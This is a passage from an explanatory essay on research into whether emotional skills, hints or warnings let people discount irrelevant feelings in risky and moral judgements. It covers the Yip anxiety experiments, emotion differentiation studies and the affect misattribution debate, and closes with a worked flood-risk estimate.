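Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine published by Yip's business school, describes their two experiments. In the first, 108 students in Toronto took a test of emotional intelligence. Some then had a minute to prepare a speech, which they thought the experimenters would film and show to other students. The rest prepared a grocery list. Everyone then chose between a guaranteed dollar and a one-in-ten chance of ten dollars. Among the students made anxious by the speech task, 48.3% of those with higher scores took the gamble, compared with 16.7% of those with lower scores.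 The scores made much less difference among students who prepared a grocery list.

The second experiment, with 132 people, tested whether a hint could substitute for the skill. The experimenters told some of the people preparing a speech that they might feel worried because speeches make people anxious. Everyone could then leave an email address for information about a flu vaccination clinic, and the experimenters had told them that going without the vaccine was the riskier option. The table shows how many of those preparing a speech took the riskier option.

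| | Lower emotional understanding | Higher emotional understanding |
|---|---|---|
| No hint about the source of the anxiety | 7.3% | 65.9% |
| Hint about the source | 46% | 49.8% |

The hint is the strongest part of the evidence, because the experimenters chose who received it. Test scores, by contrast, may reflect general intelligence or education, which could affect responses to a gamble or a vaccine for other reasons. But the figures are surprisingly large. A short assignment about a speech seems to have made almost all low scorers seek information about vaccination. The hint also lowered the figure for high scorers, from 65.9% to 49.8%, although it should have given them no new information. With four groups of about 33 people, chance could easily produce a change of that size, and could also have inflated the larger differences.

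There is also some doubt about the effect the skill is supposed to remove. The meta-analysis of 28 experiments on risky choices found no evidence that fear affects these choices. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) compared a standard way of inducing fear with a more natural one based on a real event. It found carryover effects only in men, and its results cast doubt on some of the links others had reported between particular emotions and risk-taking.

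Yip also points out that removing the effect of anxiety did not necessarily make people's choices wiser. The gamble was worth a dollar on average, the same as the certain payment, and people who ignored their anxiety became less likely to ask about a vaccine. An irrelevant feeling can push someone towards a sensible decision, and removing its effect may then leave them worse off.

Cameron, Payne and Doris (2013), in *Morality in high definition*, studied a narrower skill called emotion differentiation, the ability to make fine distinctions between one's own emotions. People who have it describe themselves as disgusted, ashamed or irritated where others would just say they feel bad. In one experiment, unrelated disgust made moral judgements harsher only among people who were poor at this skill. In another, encouraging people to distinguish between their emotions reduced the influence of disgust.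 Keltner and colleagues found something similar with specific emotion words.

The attempts to repeat this finding are confusing. In *Relevance of Emotions in Morality*, Heffner and Cameron (2013), supervised by Payne, found that emotion differentiation made no difference to the effect of disgust. They noted that participants had rated only a few acts and had used their earlier answers to guide later ones. But the subtitle of Heffner's thesis, from the same year and with the same main title, states that differentiation does make a difference. More importantly, Landy and Goodwin put the average effect of disgust on moral judgement at about a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need many thousands of participants to show that a skill halves an effect that small.

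### Warnings that did not work

People don't always discount a feeling after a clear warning about its source, as Keith Payne and colleagues found in 2005 with a method called the affect misattribution procedure. On each trial, participants see a pleasant or unpleasant picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a Chinese character that they can't read. They then say whether the character is more or less pleasant than average, and their answers are more favourable after pleasant pictures. Psychologists use the procedure to measure attitudes that people may not want to admit, for example by showing pictures of politicians or ethnic groups.

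Payne and colleagues warned some participants that the pictures could bias their answers, explained in which direction, and asked them to resist. The pictures still influenced their answers. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, these participants must have misjudged the size of the influence or been unable to adjust for it, since they knew its direction and had a reason to correct it.

However, Yoav Bar-Anan and Brian Nosek argued in 2012 that some participants rate the pictures on purpose. Most of the effect came from participants who, when asked afterwards, said they had done so. If so, the warning would have failed because some people did not follow the instructions, and the experiment would be weak evidence about whether people can correct a bias. Payne and colleagues replied that participants may have noticed that their answers matched the pictures and wrongly inferred that they had intended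 this.

The dispute later moved from intention to awareness. In 2023 Sean Hughes and colleagues reported that the effect was much larger on trials where people said the picture had influenced them, which seemed to show that the effect depends on people being aware of the influence. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues replied in 2024 with seven experiments that found the same pattern when participants judged whether a picture had influenced somebody else, and even when the picture appeared only after the answer and so could not have influenced it. People seem to report an influence whenever the picture and the answer match. This is good evidence that such reports are a poor guide to what caused the answers, and it weakens the case that the effect depends on awareness.

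Differences between the two tasks may explain why people can discount the influence of an odd room but not of a picture. The student in the room had one lasting feeling and a single question to answer, and she could draw on her whole life to answer it. A participant in the procedure has to separate two faint reactions that occur a fraction of a second apart, then do so again on the next trial, where she may have to correct in the opposite direction. She also knows nothing about the character except how it looks. She corrects too little or not at all, although Schwarz's account might lead one to expect overcorrection because she has no other information. Overcorrection may require a feeling that lasts long enough for people to notice it and think about it.

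### An estimate after bad news

Suppose the woman whose friend is ill wants to give the interviewer a fair answer. On an ordinary day she would put the chance of a flood in the next ten years at 30%, but in her present mood 34% comes to mind. These numbers are invented, but a small effect would produce a gap of about 4 points. She doesn't know how large the gap is, or whether there is one.

A step counts as "tested" here if several experiments, even small ones, have varied it and found that it reduced the influence of a feeling. It is "partly tested" if the evidence is indirect or comes from one or two experiments.

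| What she does | Status |
|---|---|
| Notices that she feels low and traces the feeling to the news about her friend | Tested, though mostly on judgements other than risk |
| Asks whether the news has any bearing on the river | Partly tested, in choices about risk |
| Looks for other information about floods | Partly tested, because people who discounted a feeling seemed to turn to what else they knew |
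| Builds a new estimate instead of taking a guess off the old one | Only plausible |
| Writes down her reasons as if she had to defend them | Partly tested, with anger and punishment |
| Puts off forming an opinion until the mood has passed | Partly tested, with a product |

She finds that the river has flooded the town three times in the past hundred years. If the chance is 3% in any year, the chance of at least one flood in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. She remembers that recent winters have been wetter, so she answers 29%, without having had to work out how her mood affected her first figure.

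The record would also help if her mood had brought the flooded cellar to mind, because its hundred winters include the dry ones she had failed to recall. She can still go wrong at the last step, because she has to judge how much "a little" is, and gloom may make the wetter winters seem more ominous than they are. If she writes "up 3 points for wetter winters", she can at least see how much she has added and look at it again when she feels better.

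If she has already told the interviewer 34%, waiting until tomorrow will help only if she then works from the flood record instead of her remembered answer.
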